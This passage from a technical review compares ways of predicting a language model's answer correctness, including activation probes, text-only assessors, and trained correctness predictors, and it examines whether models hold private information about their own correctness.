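Programming is a good subject for probes because a computer can grade the answers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with automatic tests. The model's first attempt passed on 40.1% of them. Di Cicco then trained a logistic regression to predict these results from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The regression's AUROC was 0.881.

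Di Cicco randomly split the problems into 80% for training and 20% for testing. To keep the choice of layer from inflating the result, Di Cicco chose the layer and the strength of the penalty using only the training set, then scored the test set. The 0.881 is an average over 50 such splits. Di Cicco reports a margin of ±0.008, but the splits all reuse the same 444 problems, so the uncertainty about performance on new problems is larger.

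Di Cicco also tested whether the probe was just detecting long prompts. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models that used only length did no better. Di Cicco then used a linear fit to predict each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted those predictions, and retrained the probe. Its AUROC fell only to 0.842.

Length is a weak baseline, though. The problems came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not control for tier or topic. Di Cicco also stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so a probe could improve its predictions by recognising problems that need long programs. A competent programmer could probably predict many of the failures from the problem text alone. The result shows that activations are useful for predicting this one model's correctness, but it does not establish whether the predictions rely on information about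 the model or about the problem.

An early forecast would have been useful here because retrying rarely helped. Di Cicco gave the model up to four more attempts at each of the 266 problems it had failed, showing it the error messages each time, but it solved only 20.

### Whether the probe only recognises hard questions

The main objection to probes is that a model's activations also contain information about the question, such as its topic. Suppose a model is good at science and bad at history. A probe that detects history questions will predict the model's failures quite well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

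*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) identifies several such shortcuts in popular datasets. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3-8B's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many domains. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Some questions have several right answers but only one in the answer key. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as wrong. A probe can learn which kinds of question have this defect.

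To measure how well shortcuts could predict correctness, Seo and colleagues used a language model with only 22.7 million parameters, small enough to know very few facts, to turn each question into numbers. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. This control is effectively an assessor, though they don't call it one. Its AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 0.826 across six datasets. They also separated the training and test questions by domain in two of the datasets, ParaRel and Explain, whose questions need longer answers.

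| | Probe on activations | Question text alone |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.576 |
| Explain, same domains | 0.847 | 0.694 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 |

On ParaRel, a small model that saw only the question text could get most of the probe's original score. The probe did much worse in new domains, but its lead over the small model roughly doubled, from about 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that some of its signal came from Llama-3-8B. On Explain, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07. Seo and colleagues treat the lead as Llama-3-8B's self-awareness, but this overstates self-awareness if part of the lead comes from features of the question that Llama-3-8B picked up and the small model missed.

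The trivia results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also support the objection. Their assessor, which used only the question text, beat the probe on five of the six models, although the probe did better on several unfamiliar factual subjects.

There is also direct evidence that activations represent difficulty in general. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes two kinds of probe trained on the same pre-answer activations, one to predict how hard people find a question and the other to predict how often the model succeeds. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate, and the correlation for success rate fell as one model's reasoning effort rose. Both kinds of probe beat predictions from word counts and question length. A probe that beats such simple baselines, as the code probe beat prompt length, may therefore still have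 mostly learned what people find hard.

### Holding the question fixed

The cleanest way to control for question difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers that the model sampled for the same question. A probe that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish these answers, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for all of them, so the probe must also read at least the beginning of each answer.

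In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran the test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions were artificial logic puzzles, and the probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Kirin excluded attempts in which an automatic check found an answer within those tokens. An earlier version of the study cut the text just before the line marked as the final answer, but 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe on that text may be checking an answer rather than predicting one.

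With the earlier cut, the probe's AUROC on a first set of puzzles was 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Kirin then wrote 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the baseline simple facts about each one, such as the length of the proof it needed. On these puzzles, the baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero. Puzzle difficulty could therefore account for much of the probe's apparent ability to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

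Puzzle difficulty could not explain all of the probe's success. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe gave the right one the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. Both mostly identified attempts in which the model would soon commit to a wrong answer, so a reader who knew what to look for could have seen the warning in the text. Kirin also found that the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty on this task, and the same test on school mathematics was inconclusive.

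Controls are less direct for a probe on the prompt alone. Researchers can compare it with a strong assessor on the same questions, test it on topics missing from its training data, and compare its predictions on questions of similar rated difficulty. They can also train a probe on another model's activations to predict the target model's success, as Ashuach and colleagues did. Di Cicco's study uses none of these controls.

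### Recall, confidence and truth

A probe may detect something about the model without detecting whether its answer will be true. Cheang and colleagues argue that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something it associates with the subject. For example, a model may use the same association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", though only the first answer is right.

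They tested this by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They classed a wrong answer as association-driven if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. For Llama, detectors based on internal signals had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on association-driven errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other wrong answers. Association-driven errors are also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. A probe may therefore work well for obscure subjects, about which the model has nothing to recall, but miss many of the errors about famous ones.

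The scores that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues examined by hand fit this account. When Mistral 7B gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but a wrong answer for A. A. Milne, off by ten years, also scored high. Some models replied "I don't know" without being instructed to, and these questions scored even lower than the ones the models got wrong. The probe's direction therefore seems to measure confidence, which usually but not always accompanies a correct answer.

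Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from self-judgement by asking four open models whether their own answers were correct. Lu trained a difference-of-means probe on correctness labels in one subject, either mathematics or film facts, and tested it in the other on right answers that the model had confidently rejected and wrong answers that it had confidently accepted. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones, so it tracked the model's self-judgement instead of correctness. Training a probe on correctness labels evidently does not guarantee that it measures correctness, though Lu used activations from the end of the answer, and a probe on the question might behave differently.

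If probes mostly measure confidence, token probabilities should provide some of the same signal. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's design and training. For someone who already has token probabilities, a probe adds only this remaining signal.

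### A probe needs labels too

Like an assessor, a probe learns from correctness labels. Its weights fit the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe and new labels. Training a probe takes little compute once the activations exist. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, after spending most of their computing time collecting activations. Scoring a new question requires the target model to process the prompt but not to write an answer.

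## The case for a separately trained assessor

Someone who has collected correctness labels to train a probe can use the same labels to train an assessor, which needs only the text of each question. The assessor can therefore be used for a model that runs on another company's servers. An assessor can also learn from the records of many models at once.

A model that takes a 10,000-question exam produces 10,000 correctness labels, but developers usually publish only the average. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposed using the individual results to train a predictor, called an assessor. The assessor is written R̂(r | π, μ), the estimated probability of result r when a system with profile π faces situation μ. For a language model, π could be its name and size, μ the text of a question, and r a right or wrong answer. If the model averages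 80% on the exam, an assessor can still predict a 95% chance of a right answer on one question and 40% on another. The paper recommended that every deployed AI system come with its own assessor.

### Building an assessor

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built what they believed was the first assessor for language models. The target models did data wrangling, which meant converting messy spreadsheet entries into a standard format. One task was to convert dates and times written in many styles and time zones into Central European time.

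To collect labels, Zhou and colleagues took results for four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models, and counted an output as right only if it matched the correct entry exactly. This gave them about 232,000 records, each with a model, a prompt and a label. They put all the records for each entry in either the training data or the test data, never both. Otherwise the assessor could have learned that one model failed on an entry and used this to predict another model's failure on it.

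The next step is to turn each prompt into numbers. Zhou and colleagues used 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether a piece of text contains digits or an @ sign, and computed them for every piece of text in the prompt. A prompt with two worked examples contains two inputs, two outputs and the new input, which makes 5 × 54 = 270 features. They also added facts about the target model, such as its number of parameters.

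They then fitted a random forest, which combines by vote the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the prompt. Theirs had 100 trees and needed roughly 1,450 comparisons per prediction, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a model with billions of parameters.

The assessor, a very small model that never ran GPT-3, predicted GPT-3's correctness on new prompts almost as well as GPT-3's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its output. The assessor's AUROC was 0.916, and that of GPT-3's confidence was 0.929. The gap was wider for the largest GPT-3, at 0.917 against 0.944. The assessor was also less well calibrated, though Zhou and colleagues thought rescaling could improve this.

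Some of that AUROC was easy to achieve because accuracy rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt. In earlier tests, the largest GPT-3 converted 56% of entries correctly with one example and almost 90% with ten. An assessor could therefore rank many prompts correctly just by counting examples, which would not help a user whose prompts all have the same number.

The last step is to choose a cut-off. Suppose a right answer is worth V, a wrong one does harm H, and running the model costs C. If p is the assessor's estimate, using the model pays when pV − (1 − p)H > C, which means when

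p > (C + H) / (V + H).

With V = 10, H = 30 and C = 1, the cut-off is 31/40, or about 0.78. If wrong answers do no harm (H = 0), the cut-off falls to 0.1. The rule uses p as a probability, so it works only if the assessor is well calibrated.

Zhou and colleagues tried a very low cut-off, rejecting prompts that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. It rejected 5,340 of GPT-3's roughly 24,600 test prompts, and GPT-3 failed on 5,114 of them. This would have saved about a fifth of the computing and avoided 46% of the failures, but lost 226 right answers. About 31% of the answers to the remaining prompts were still wrong, so a cut-off that saves computing can be far too low to make a system reliable. The assessor was also poorly calibrated on the rejected prompts, since GPT-3 succeeded on 4.2% of them although the assessor had given each less than a 1% chance.

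### Keeping the answer from the assessor

An assessor would usually predict better if it could read the target model's answer, but Pacchiardi and colleagues forbid this in PredictaBoard, partly to avoid wasting compute on bad answers and partly to prevent manipulation. Training a model on human approval can make its answers more persuasive without making them more accurate, and those answers may mislead an assessor just as they mislead people.

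An assessor that uses the target model's activations, as PredictaBoard allows, is less protected against manipulation, because training that rewarded the model for favourable predictions could in principle change those activations too. Only an assessor that relies solely on the question text is fully independent of the model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two hypothetical self-driving systems to explain why predictability matters. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other makes fewer errors overall but at random. The first is safer despite its lower average performance, because its driver knows when to take over.

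Their experiments used 41 language models, three of them versions of GPT-4o and the rest open models. They trained assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and tested them on other questions from it. Every assessor used only the question text. They combined four methods of turning text into numbers, from counts of word sequences to OpenAI's embeddings, with three classifiers. This gave 12 assessors per model, or 492 assessor-model pairs.

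Most of the assessors were slightly better or slightly worse than guessing, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. No method of representing the text was consistently best. The best pairs of model and assessor could answer a good share of the questions if users tolerated a 20% error rate, a lenient limit given that the most accurate model already got 75% right. The share fell sharply at a tolerance of 10% or 5%, and was close to zero for every pair at stricter tolerances.

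The assessors did worse still on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that none of them had trained on, with the largest drop in calibration. The pairs that did best on these tasks were not the ones that had done best on MMLU-Pro, so a good score on familiar questions was a poor guide to choosing an assessor for unfamiliar ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that assessors achieved high AUROCs only for accurate models. For weak models, no assessor gave better probabilities than a constant prediction of the model's average accuracy. Assessors using the richest text representations often did worst, which suggests that they had memorised chance patterns in their training data. The assessors may have done poorly on weak models partly because many of those models' right answers on a multiple-choice exam are lucky guesses, which no predictor can anticipate.

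One of the best assessors, which predicted GPT-4o's correctness, made understandable mistakes. Its most confident wrong predictions of success were for short questions, many of which look straightforward, and its most confident wrong predictions of failure were for very long ones, often about law or engineering. For example, it gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of correctly answering a long question about a shop owner who carried cash into Canada without reporting it, and GPT-4o got it right. An assessor like this has learned which questions look hard, but how hard a question looks is only loosely related to whether the model will fail it.

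### Trivia is easier to predict than exams

PredictaBoard's results look much worse than the 0.852 that an assessor scored on Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers, though that assessor also used OpenAI embeddings. The kind of question seems to explain much of the difference, because other researchers found the same contrast when they tested one method on both kinds.

In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to turn each question into numbers, then trained a simple probe on those numbers to predict whether a stronger model would answer correctly. They had only black-box access to the stronger model. The probe is an external assessor because the numbers come from a different model than the one it assesses. The study covered 15 small models and two stronger models on six benchmarks.

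With Llama3-8B as the small model, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, but only 0.643 on MMLU, the exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed. The method was also weaker on other benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning. This is likely because a trivia question often depends on a single fact and its wording shows how obscure that fact is, while the wording of an exam question shows its subject but not whether the model will make a mistake while working out the answer.

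Zhu and colleagues found that using the predictions to decide when to abstain raised accuracy among the accepted answers by up to 17.9%. Among the small models used as assessors, size mattered less than how well the model's representation of the questions matched the pattern of the target model's successes. The assessors transferred poorly from one dataset to another, so Zhu and colleagues recommend them only for questions like those in the training data.

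### Swapping the predictor

An assessor without access to the target model would be at a serious disadvantage if the target had useful private information about its own chances of being correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an advantage by having two models predict their own and each other's correctness.

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answered MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with access to the correct answers graded their answers. Xiao and colleagues then trained each model on about 10,000 of those grades by adjusting a small set of added weights. The prompt named the target model and asked whether it had answered correctly, and the score was the probability of "yes". In another version, the prompt contained only the question and asked whether the target model would answer it correctly. Llama's estimate for itself in this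 version is P(IK), while Qwen is an assessor when it makes the estimate for Llama. The two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so the training should have affected them similarly.

Xiao and colleagues tested each predictor on about 3,500 other questions. These were the AUROCs:

| Predictor | Target model | Question alone | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
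| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the models were shown the answer being assessed, Qwen predicted correctness better than Llama did, both for its own answers and for Llama's. On Llama's answers, Qwen scored 0.875 and Llama scored 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. A predictor that can answer a question correctly can compare its own answer with the one it is assessing.

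That knowledge helps much less without the answer, so any private information should be easier to see. Llama had no advantage in predicting its own success, but Qwen predicted its own slightly better than Llama did (0.763 against 0.732). Xiao and colleagues give more weight to how often the yes-or-no predictions were right, which differed by less than one percentage point between the two predictors for either target. They conclude that the models have little or no private information about their correctness.

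That measure is too blunt to support the conclusion by itself. The predictions about Qwen were right about 83% of the time and those about Llama about 78%, and someone who predicted success on every question would have done about as well. The AUROCs are better evidence, and they show an advantage for one model and none for the other. (Critics also reply that questions which both models answer correctly can hide a private signal.)

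A wider comparison without any training supports the same conclusion as the results with answers. Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models judge themselves and one another, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. For example, it scored 0.822 at predicting Gemma3-4B's correctness, while Gemma3-4B scored 0.587 at predicting its own. For choosing a predictor, the judge's ability mattered far more than whether it was judging itself.

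### Learning from eight models at once

If a model has little advantage in judging itself, each model does not need its own separately trained predictor. Xiao and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B on the correctness labels of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The predictor received each question, the answer and the name of the model that gave the answer. Because it reads the answer, it is not an assessor in the narrow sense, and the fair comparison is with P(True).

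The table gives AUROCs on MMLU for the target model's own P(True), for a Qwen3-8B trained only on that target's labels, and for the general predictor. The general predictor was not trained on labels from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B.

| Target model | Its own P(True) | Trained on this target | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
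| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

An 8-billion-parameter model judged Llama3-70B's answers far better than Llama3-70B did when simply asked whether they were correct. The smaller model's calibration error was also much lower, 0.025 compared with 0.200. But the advantage nearly disappeared for Qwen3-32B, the only one of the three models built for long reasoning, whose untrained P(True) was already good. One model cannot establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that current models have the same large gap as Llama3-70B.

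Xiao and colleagues also compared the general predictor with stated confidence. When Qwen3-8B had no training on the labels and wrote its confidence as a percentage, it scored 0.805 on Llama3.1-8B's answers and 0.738 on Gemma3-27B's. After training on the eight models' labels, it scored 0.890 and 0.865. The comparison shows how much training on past results adds, but it does not measure how well Llama or Gemma can state their own confidence, because in both cases the confidence came from Qwen3-8B rather than the model that answered.

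The results are better evidence about trained self-assessment. A Qwen3-8B trained on its own labels had an AUROC of 0.835 when judging itself, and the general predictor, built from the same model, had 0.867. Training on other models' successes and failures helped the general predictor judge Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain came from having more examples, because the general predictor trained on eight sets of labels and each specialised predictor on only one. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds for as long as it helped, the specialised predictor for Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.857 to 0.894 and the general one from 0.890 to 0.912, which roughly halved the gap.

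### What the general predictor relies on

To find out what the general predictor had learned, Xiao and colleagues trained versions of it on less information. For Llama3.1-8B, a version that received only the question had an AUROC of 0.781. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised it to 0.852, and adding the full text of the response raised it to 0.890.

Only the 0.781 comes from an assessor in the narrow sense, one that does not see the answer. It is still higher than the 0.735 of an assessor trained on Llama3.1-8B alone, so learning from several models helps even in this case. That is plausible because models tend to get the same questions wrong. But much of the general predictor's success comes from checking answers.

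The gain from the full response is more worrying. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to phrasing, since "I believe the answer is 4" suggests more doubt than a plain "4". But further training can change a model's phrasing, and training it to sound certain would remove this clue or make it misleading. PredictaBoard's ban on reading answers is meant to avoid this weakness, though here it would lower AUROC by about 0.11.

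Removing the target model's name from the version of the predictor that received just the question and the chosen letter lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned therefore applied to language models in general.

For a system that may abstain, with errors limited to 5% of accepted answers, the general predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own token-probability confidence and 10.8% more than a predictor trained only for that model. It took only about an eighth of a second per answer.

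Transfer to a new dataset was harder than transfer to a new model. Xiao and colleagues tested the MMLU-trained predictor on TriviaQA, where it ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did (AUROC of 0.896 versus 0.895), but its calibration error was much higher (0.105 versus 0.023). Rescaling its scores using labels for 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031.

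This looks more encouraging than the poor transfer that Zhu and colleagues reported, but the two predictors use different inputs. A predictor that reads answers can use its own knowledge of trivia to judge them, even if it was trained to judge answers to exam questions. An assessor that reads only the question needs information about which trivia questions the target model tends to fail, and exam results contain little of it.

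### Labels cost money and go out of date

The usual objection to assessors is that they need correctness labels, as probes also do. The strength of this objection depends on how many labels an assessor needs and how long those labels stay accurate.

Some labels are already available. Pacchiardi and colleagues took the results for 38 of their 41 models from a public leaderboard. But these labels cover only benchmark questions, and the BIG-Bench Hard results suggest that an assessor trained on them may fail on questions from a company's customers. For specialised work such as legal advice, the company would probably have to pay experts to grade answers.

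Correctness labels from older models can reduce the number an assessor needs for a new one. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) tested a new model on a small reference set of questions and recorded which it got right. A general assessor, trained on results from earlier models, then used that record to predict whether the new model would answer other questions correctly. On questions like those in its training data, the assessor did about as well as assessors trained on the new model's full results. Randomly chosen reference questions worked as well as those picked by more elaborate methods. On unfamiliar kinds of question, performance was worse and no method was clearly best.

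An assessor without information about the particular model can work only to the extent that models succeed and fail on the same questions. *LLM Router* (2026) collected labels for several groups of models on exam, expert-knowledge and programming questions. The frontier models all succeeded on 24% of the questions and all failed on 14%. On the other 62%, some succeeded and others failed, so an assessor needs information about the particular model. The small models had mixed results on 86% of the questions.

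Researchers who build routers, systems that choose which of several models should answer each question, have worked on the same problem. Their results suggest that a modest number of labels is often enough. *LatentRouter* (2026) tests a router for models that process images as well as text. When a model that the router had not trained on was added, the average score was 0.771 with no labels for the new model, 0.793 with 128 and 0.801 with all of them. In *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026), a router needed only eight labelled examples from a new model to beat competitors that had been refitted to include it. *Federate the Router* (2026) labels 10% of the prompts and trains one small new component, leaving the rest of the router unchanged.

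However, routing is easier than deciding when to abstain. A router only has to choose a good model from those available, and its choice may be right even when its probabilities are wrong. Abstaining often enough to keep errors below 5% requires accurate probabilities, so these label counts are probably too low for that.

Reading the answer can reduce the number of labels further. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) predicted quality scores for long outputs such as summaries and code with as few as 16 labelled examples. The predictor took as input the target model's stated confidence or the agreement among several of its outputs, and learned only how to convert that number into a quality score. It needs little training because it relies mostly on the model's self-assessment, but this means it is no longer independent of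 the model.

Updates are a harder problem, because they can change which questions a model gets wrong even when they improve it overall. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, calls the result "router staleness". *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports an example from a task in which models grade how relevant a text is to a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had got right. An assessor trained on the older version's labels would have learned from successes that the newer version did not repeat.

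If people knew in advance which cases an update would break, they could relabel only those. The title of another paper, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), suggests that no signal predicts these cases universally.

Updating labels takes less compute if only the problems that the old version failed are rerun and the new version is assumed to solve the rest. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a test of this shortcut on five models that write code. It kept the models in the same order of overall performance, apart from one tie, but some new versions failed problems that the old ones had solved. Missing these failures does little harm when ranking models, but it makes the shortcut a bad way to train an assessor. The training data would record every new failure as a success, making the assessor overconfident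 about the problems that the update had broken. Relabelling a random sample avoids this bias.

Past results can also be kept in a searchable store instead of being trained into the predictor's weights. Xiao and colleagues found the five most similar past questions and added them to the predictor's prompt, along with the target model's answers and grades. For Gemma3-27B's answers on MMLU, this raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit. After an update, someone could replace the stored results without retraining anything. However, each prediction took about 2.6 seconds, roughly twenty times as long as with the trained predictor, and the ranking was worse.

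Even untrained self-assessment needs fresh correctness labels after a model update, to check whether the cut-off for accepting answers still works. If the new version is more confident when it is wrong, a cut-off of 0.8 that used to keep errors below 5% may no longer do so.

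## Whether a model holds private information about its own correctness

A model has a private signal if it holds information about its own correctness that is hidden from outside observers. If models have such a signal, outside predictors will miss some failures however many labels they learn from, and access to a model's activations is more useful. Otherwise, self-assessment has no built-in advantage, and the best predictor is whichever has the best information, which could be the model itself, a stronger model, or an assessor trained on many past results.

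A probe can predict a model's correctness well without detecting private information, because activations also reflect how hard a question would look to anyone. A more useful test compares the target model with an outsider that has the same questions and correctness labels. Xiao and colleagues did this by having two models predict each other's success, and concluded that models have little or no private information. Ashuach and colleagues made a similar comparison with activations and argued that the usual way of scoring it can hide a private signal.

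### A model's own activations against its peers'

Ashuach and colleagues treat a model's activations at the end of a question as a mixture of public and private information. The public part is what any capable model could extract from the question, such as its topic and the people mentioned in it. The private part is specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant fact.

To separate private from public information, researchers trained probes to predict one model's correctness from different models' activations. For example, one probe used Qwen2.5-7B's activations on a question to predict whether Qwen would answer it correctly, and another used Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the same question to predict the same thing. Both probes learned from Qwen's correctness labels. If the useful information is all public, Llama's activations should work about as well as Qwen's.

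Llama, Qwen and a third open model, Gemma-2-9B, each served in turn as the target and as the outside peer. An embedding model of similar size, which does not answer questions, served as another outsider. Three of the five datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school problems). The researchers removed the supporting documents from HotpotQA, so the models had to answer from memory. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

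On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage in predicting its correctness. In mathematics, both the peers and the embedding model matched them. On factual questions, they were slightly better than the embedding model but no better than the best peer for two of the three models. Gemma's own activations led by about 0.02, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so Gemma may simply represent questions well.

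### How agreement can hide a private signal

On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a peer's success is a good substitute for information about the target model.

Suppose a target model and a peer model agree in this sense on 800 of 1,000 questions. One predictor has all the peer's results but no information about the target, so it predicts that the target will succeed whenever the peer does. Another uses a private signal from the target that is right 75% of the time on every kind of question.

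| Correct predictions | 800 agreements | 200 disagreements | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that knows the peer's results | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Predictor with the target's private signal | 600 | 150 | 750 |

The predictor with no information about the target is more accurate overall, even though the target's private signal correctly predicts 150 results that the peer's record gets wrong. The totals alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the target has no private signal. A real probe on a peer's activations doesn't predict the peer's results perfectly, but any information it captures about the peer's success will raise its accuracy in the same way.

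Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested their probes on only the questions where the target and the peer had opposite labels. They did not retrain the probes on them, because a probe could then have learned to detect the peer's success and predict the opposite for the target. The target's own activations gave better predictions than the peers' for all three models on all three factual datasets, but still gave no advantage in mathematics. Replacing logistic regression with small neural networks gave similar results.

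The reported factual advantage of about 5% is the share of the gap between the best peer's AUROC and a perfect score that is closed by using the target's own activations. It equals (S − P) / (1 − P), where S is the AUROC from the target's activations and P is the best peer's AUROC. For example, if P is 0.50 and S is 0.534, the advantage is 0.034 / 0.50 = 6.8%, although the AUROC is only 0.034 higher.

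The differences in AUROC below come from a follow-up test that added a much larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and a peer. A positive difference means the target's own activations did better than the best peer's.

| Target model | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
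| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 |

The larger model, Qwen-3-32B, was a harder test for the private signal because it could extract more public information from each question. On the disagreements, seven of the smaller models' nine advantages were still statistically significant. Qwen-3-32B had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka. The effect is therefore not limited to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, though one 32-billion-parameter model is little evidence about frontier systems.

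The advantage is also small in absolute terms. The reported percentages imply that probes on the target's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.58 on the disagreements, which is close to chance. Averaging over layers lowers these figures, because early layers carry little of the signal. At the best layers, the smaller models' advantage ranged from 0.030 to 0.081, but their AUROCs were still below 0.6.

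On factual questions, the target's activations had no advantage over its peers' in the early layers. The advantage became reliable from about layer 10 to 15 and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from each model's attempt to recall a fact. On MATH, the advantage was close to zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the peers' activations did better at most depths, though each pair of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

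Ashuach and colleagues explain the contrast by what makes each kind of question hard. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any model can detect, while that of a factual question depends partly on what a particular model happened to memorise.

Another experiment shows how much of the probes' success comes from a question's subject. The researchers kept only the names and nouns, put them into a sentence beginning "This text discusses", and trained probes on the target's activations for that sentence. These probes kept between 54% and 75% of the above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K, where words like "savings account" are unrelated to how hard the arithmetic is. A model's familiarity with a name is mostly public information, since all models are trained on a lot of text about famous people. It could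 still be partly private if one model's training data included more about a minor figure than other models' data did.

### Whether testing on disagreements is fair

Questions on which two models disagree are likely to be near the limit of what both know, so probes might perform unusually on them for reasons unrelated to private information. Ashuach and colleagues reply that unusual difficulty should reduce all the probes' performance equally, but performance fell more for probes on peer models' activations than for probes on the model's own.

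Their reply leaves a different problem, because selecting only disagreements makes a peer's useful information misleading. In the example above, the predictor based on the peer's results gets none of the 200 disagreements right, while a coin toss would get about 100. A probe on a peer's activations will be misled in the same way, but less, if it has learned anything about the peer's own success. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from this effect rather than from extra information in the target's activations.

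This affects how large the advantage is more than whether it exists. If every model's activations held only the same public information, no probe would have learned anything specific to the peer that could cause errors. The gap on factual questions is therefore evidence that activations contain something specific to each model. To measure how much the target's activations add, one could train a probe on the peer's activations and another on both models' activations, then compare them on all the questions.

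Whether the disagreement test is fair also depends on the decision being made. If someone is choosing which of two models should answer, only the questions they disagree on matter, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong. But every question matters when deciding whether a single model should abstain, and nobody knows in advance which questions would divide the models. On the full test sets, a probe on a good peer's activations did about as well as a probe on the model's own.

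### Whether the more confident model does better

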